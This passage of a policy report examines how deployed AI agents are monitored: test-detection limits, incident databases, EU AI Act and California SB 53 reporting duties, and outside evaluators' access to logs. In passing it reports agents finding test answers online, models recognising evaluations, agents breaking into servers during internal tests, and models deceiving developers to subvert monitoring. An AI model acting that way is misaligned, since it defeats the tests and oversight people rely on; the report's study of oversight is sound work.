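| Results combined over | Runs | Smallest fall detected, new tasks every night | Smallest fall detected, same tasks every night |
|---|---|---|---|
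| One night | 50 | 17 points | 11 points |
| One week | 350 | 7 points | 4 points |
| 30 nights | 1,500 | 3 points | 2 points |

The last column is for an agent that always passes 20 of the tasks, always fails 10, and has an even chance of passing each of the other 20. An agent whose results varied on more tasks would be harder to monitor.

Such a tester would probably have missed most of the Claude Code faults of spring 2026. The word limits lowered one test score by 3% and lasted four days. With 50 tasks a night, the tester could detect only a fall of about six points or more over four nights, so it would have needed roughly 170 tasks a night to catch this fault. The bug that discarded reasoning affected only sessions with a break of more than an hour, which a nightly test would not normally include. The lower reasoning effort lasted 34 days, long enough for the tester to detect a fall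 of two points, but only if it had left the effort setting at its default.

A pass rate can also change for reasons unrelated to the agent's quality. Kirgis and colleagues list cybersecurity agents that found the answers to test challenges in online blogs, and a scoring bug that led one benchmark to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%. If an agent starts finding its answers online, its score may hold steady while its ability falls. The tester should therefore keep the logs of every test run and read a sample of them. The organisers of several public leaderboards, including SWE-Bench and Terminal-Bench, now release logs with their scores.

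An agent may also behave differently when its model recognises a test. Rao and colleagues note that some models have detected that they were being evaluated. Tasks that closely resemble ordinary customer requests reduce this problem, but later models may recognise a fixed set of tasks if it ends up in their training data.

### Incident databases

Incident databases collect cases from the whole industry. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes three of the main ones. The AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository accept reports from the public, while the OECD compiles its own database by monitoring reputable media for reports of harm.

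Human reports matter even for companies with extensive monitoring. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of cloud services for generative AI in which people reported 38.3% of incidents, rather than automatic monitors. But a public database includes only incidents that someone has noticed, connected with AI and thought worth reporting. The false tip to the Philadelphia police became public because Anthropic disclosed it. The slightly worse tax advice that followed a changed default setting would almost certainly never reach a database, because each accountant saw only one bad answer.

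The databases also define incidents differently. If a permission rule stops an agent from deleting a client ledger, the AI Incident Database could include the event because its definition covers near harm, whereas the OECD's definition requires actual harm. Aviation and other mature high-risk fields systematically collect reports of near misses, which show where the next accident may occur. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI.

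It is also not settled whether one faulty model that harms people at 20 firms has caused one incident or 20. An increase in recorded cases may therefore reflect more failures, more use of agents, more press coverage or a different way of counting. Databases help people find examples of a fault, but they are a poor measure of how common it is. They can alert an operator to a fault in progress only if many people report it quickly.

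### The EU's chain of duties

Regulators can require companies to keep records and explain failures. The EU's AI Act does this mainly for high-risk systems. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that an agent isn't automatically high-risk. It falls into this class if it is a regulated product or intended as a safety component of one, or if its intended use lies in one of eight areas, such as education, justice or employment. An agent that ranks job applications would normally be high-risk, while the tax-advice agent for accountants probably would not.

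Under the Act, the hiring agent's developer is the "provider", which need not be the company that trained the model.

1. The developer must design the agent so that it automatically records events throughout its life (Article 12).
2. The operator must monitor the agent according to the developer's instructions, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months (Article 26).
3. If the operator has reason to think the agent presents a risk, it must inform the developer and the national authority and suspend its use. After a serious incident, it must inform the developer immediately (also Article 26).
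4. The developer must collect and analyse data on the agent's performance for as long as the agent is in use (Article 72).
5. The developer must report serious incidents to the national authority and investigate them without delay (Article 73).

The fifth duty is the closest the Act comes to requiring a diagnosis. The developer must tell the authority before changing the agent in a way that could affect a later search for the cause. Authorities can also request the automatic logs that a developer controls. The six-month minimum for keeping these logs is long enough for most slow faults, and much better than 30 days, after which the tax firm would have lost most of its baseline.

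A developer has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days to report a death, and 15 days to report other serious incidents. These periods start when the developer learns of the incident, so they don't limit how long it can go unnoticed.

For example, a prompt change on 1 March might cause the hiring agent to reject qualified applicants over 50. If the operator and developer discover this on 1 June, after complaints, and report it on the last permitted day, the authority would receive the report on 16 June, 107 days after the fault began. Unlawful age discrimination can count as a serious incident because the definition covers breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. If the agent had become slightly worse at recognising good candidates of all ages, no report would be due.

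None of this applies in full yet. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the EU gave final approval in June 2026 to postponing the high-risk duties. They will take effect on 2 December 2027 for systems in the listed areas, including employment, and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Until December 2027, an operator of a hiring agent in the EU has good reason to build the logs and procedures, but can't assume its supplier is legally required to do the same.

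### The Commission and the model providers

The Act has separate rules for providers of general-purpose models, and the European Commission enforces these itself. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate such models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

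The Commission can also request documents and information from these providers, so it could ask Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain the agents they test. But the break-ins by both companies' agents happened during internal tests, and the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. If that exemption covers those tests, the Commission could have very few powers over them, despite its strong powers over finished models.

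The Commission's powers over a model also won't help much when the fault lies elsewhere in the agent. If the hiring agent's developer wrote a bad prompt, an evaluation of the underlying model may find nothing wrong. National authorities would normally handle the agent, while the Commission's AI Office would handle the model. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that this division could delay intervention, because agents make it harder to establish which authority is responsible. Authorities also need technical experts, whom governments struggle to recruit and pay.

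### California's reporting law

California's SB 53 applies to developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose models, and covers fewer companies than the EU Act. It covers one kind of event even before anyone is harmed. The comparison below uses Sidhu and colleagues' definitions.

| | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | The system's developer | The frontier model's developer |
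| What triggers a report | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law | Death or injury from tampering with a model's weights or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; certain deception by a model |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 15 days |
| Shortest deadline | 2 days | 24 hours, for an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
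| Events without harm | Not included | Included if the model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, and this materially increases catastrophic risk |

The deception clause in California's law makes a failure of monitoring reportable in itself. It excludes tests designed to provoke such deception, so developers can test for the behaviour without having to report it each time they find it. But the law may not cover an agent that breaks into a company's server without deceiving its developer or injuring anyone, and it usually would not cover a hiring agent that discriminates. New York has adopted California's definition.

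Neither state law creates a power to stop an agent. According to Perez, state AI laws in the US impose duties to report, assess or disclose, and Congress has passed no general law on stopping AI systems. In June 2026, the federal government instead used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It restored general access on 1 July, after adding a classifier to block a known method of bypassing its safeguards. The government had disclosed no specific security finding. A regulator can therefore halt a product without having monitored it, but the company and the public may not learn what evidence would have justified the halt.

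### What continuous access would need

Outside monitoring is periodic mainly because access is temporary and reading takes time. Six people who each read a transcript every ten minutes would read 288 in an eight-hour day. If one run in 10,000 contained a serious fault, they would need about 35 working days, on average, to find one by reading at random. Each engagement also needs a contract, and each report must be checked for confidential material. Rao and colleagues list how often to monitor among their open questions, so evaluators have no agreed standard to insist on.

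Continuous access would begin with a live feed. An agent's exporter already sends finished spans to a store, and it could send selected fields to an evaluator at the same time. Times, tool names, error codes, token counts, version numbers and a judge's pass or fail would be enough for many checks. The feed would also need to send a regular signal even when the agent is idle, so that the evaluator can distinguish inactivity from a disconnected log.

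The operator could keep the text of its agents' runs private until an agreed trigger went off. It would then have to hand over the relevant traces within a fixed time, with names replaced by consistent codes. This trigger has to be harder to set off than the operator's own, since a false alarm would needlessly expose customers' records to an outsider.

Raising the threshold of the CUSUM test described earlier reduces false alarms but delays detection. An evaluator might use the test to watch 50 companies, each with 1,000 scored runs a day, for a rise in failures from 8% to 11%. At a threshold of 6, it would demand records without justification about every day and a half. At a threshold of 8, it would do so about every 12 days, but the average delay in detecting a real rise would grow from 22 hours to 30. An outside evaluator should accept that delay, because the operator's more sensitive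 monitor can still react first.

An evaluator's independence has to extend to its measurements. If the operator supplies the judge's scores, it can hide a decline by changing the judge, so the evaluator should rescore a fixed set of old runs. The evaluator also needs a contract that the operator can't end after an unwelcome alarm. Anthropic accepts part of this in principle, since its conditions for evaluators include holding no equity in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

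### Whether outsiders should see the logs

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that occasional oversight leaves regulators without the tools to monitor agents or intervene in what they do. The EU's rules are based on the assumption that a system's risks stay fairly stable after its release, but an agent's behaviour depends on where it works. Their example is an agent from Anthropic that ran a vending machine. An improved version did much better in the company's offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. A regulator who had reviewed only the office trial would have had little warning of these losses.

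Gaps in monitoring can also last longer than the interval between reports. According to the commentary on Anthropic's August report, the company disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier that it hadn't noticed earlier. An outside check that the classifier was receiving traffic might have revealed the gap within days, without anyone reading a conversation.

Companies object to outside inspection of their logs because the logs contain sensitive information as well as evidence of faults. Anthropic says some of the information relevant to its safety work could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Customer privacy is a stronger objection, because the customers have not agreed to the inspection. Replacing their names may not protect them. Sidhu and colleagues cite research on attacks that identify people in supposedly anonymous data.

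Embedded evaluators are the compromise that has gone furthest in practice. Outside scrutiny has already shown some value, since Anthropic discovered its fourth break-in while assembling transcripts for METR, though about seven months after it happened. Embedded evaluators also work inside the laboratories, where they cannot tell whether a bank's hiring agent has started to discriminate.

A live feed without text would reach those operators and expose much less about their customers. In the tax example, the drop in searches per run would have revealed the changed default. But the feed would not have shown the invented repair costs in the rental trace, where every span succeeded and the evaluation passed. It would also disclose how busy the operator is and which tools it uses, so the trade-secret objection would be weaker but would still apply.

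Perez proposes giving supervising authorities and independent evaluators an enforceable right to the evidence needed to decide whether to stop an agent. This would address the complaint that a company can withdraw access whenever it likes. Regulators in the EU already have duties of confidentiality, so trade secrecy, though a good reason to restrict publication, is a poor reason to refuse evidence to an authority investigating serious harm. The right would be of limited use to an authority that had no experts to read the logs or learned of the fault only after the operator had deleted them.

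A feed without text, combined with a legal right to the full traces after a trigger, would be worth the burden for agents that decide who gets a job or a loan, while the operator's own monitoring is probably enough for an agent that drafts internal meeting notes.
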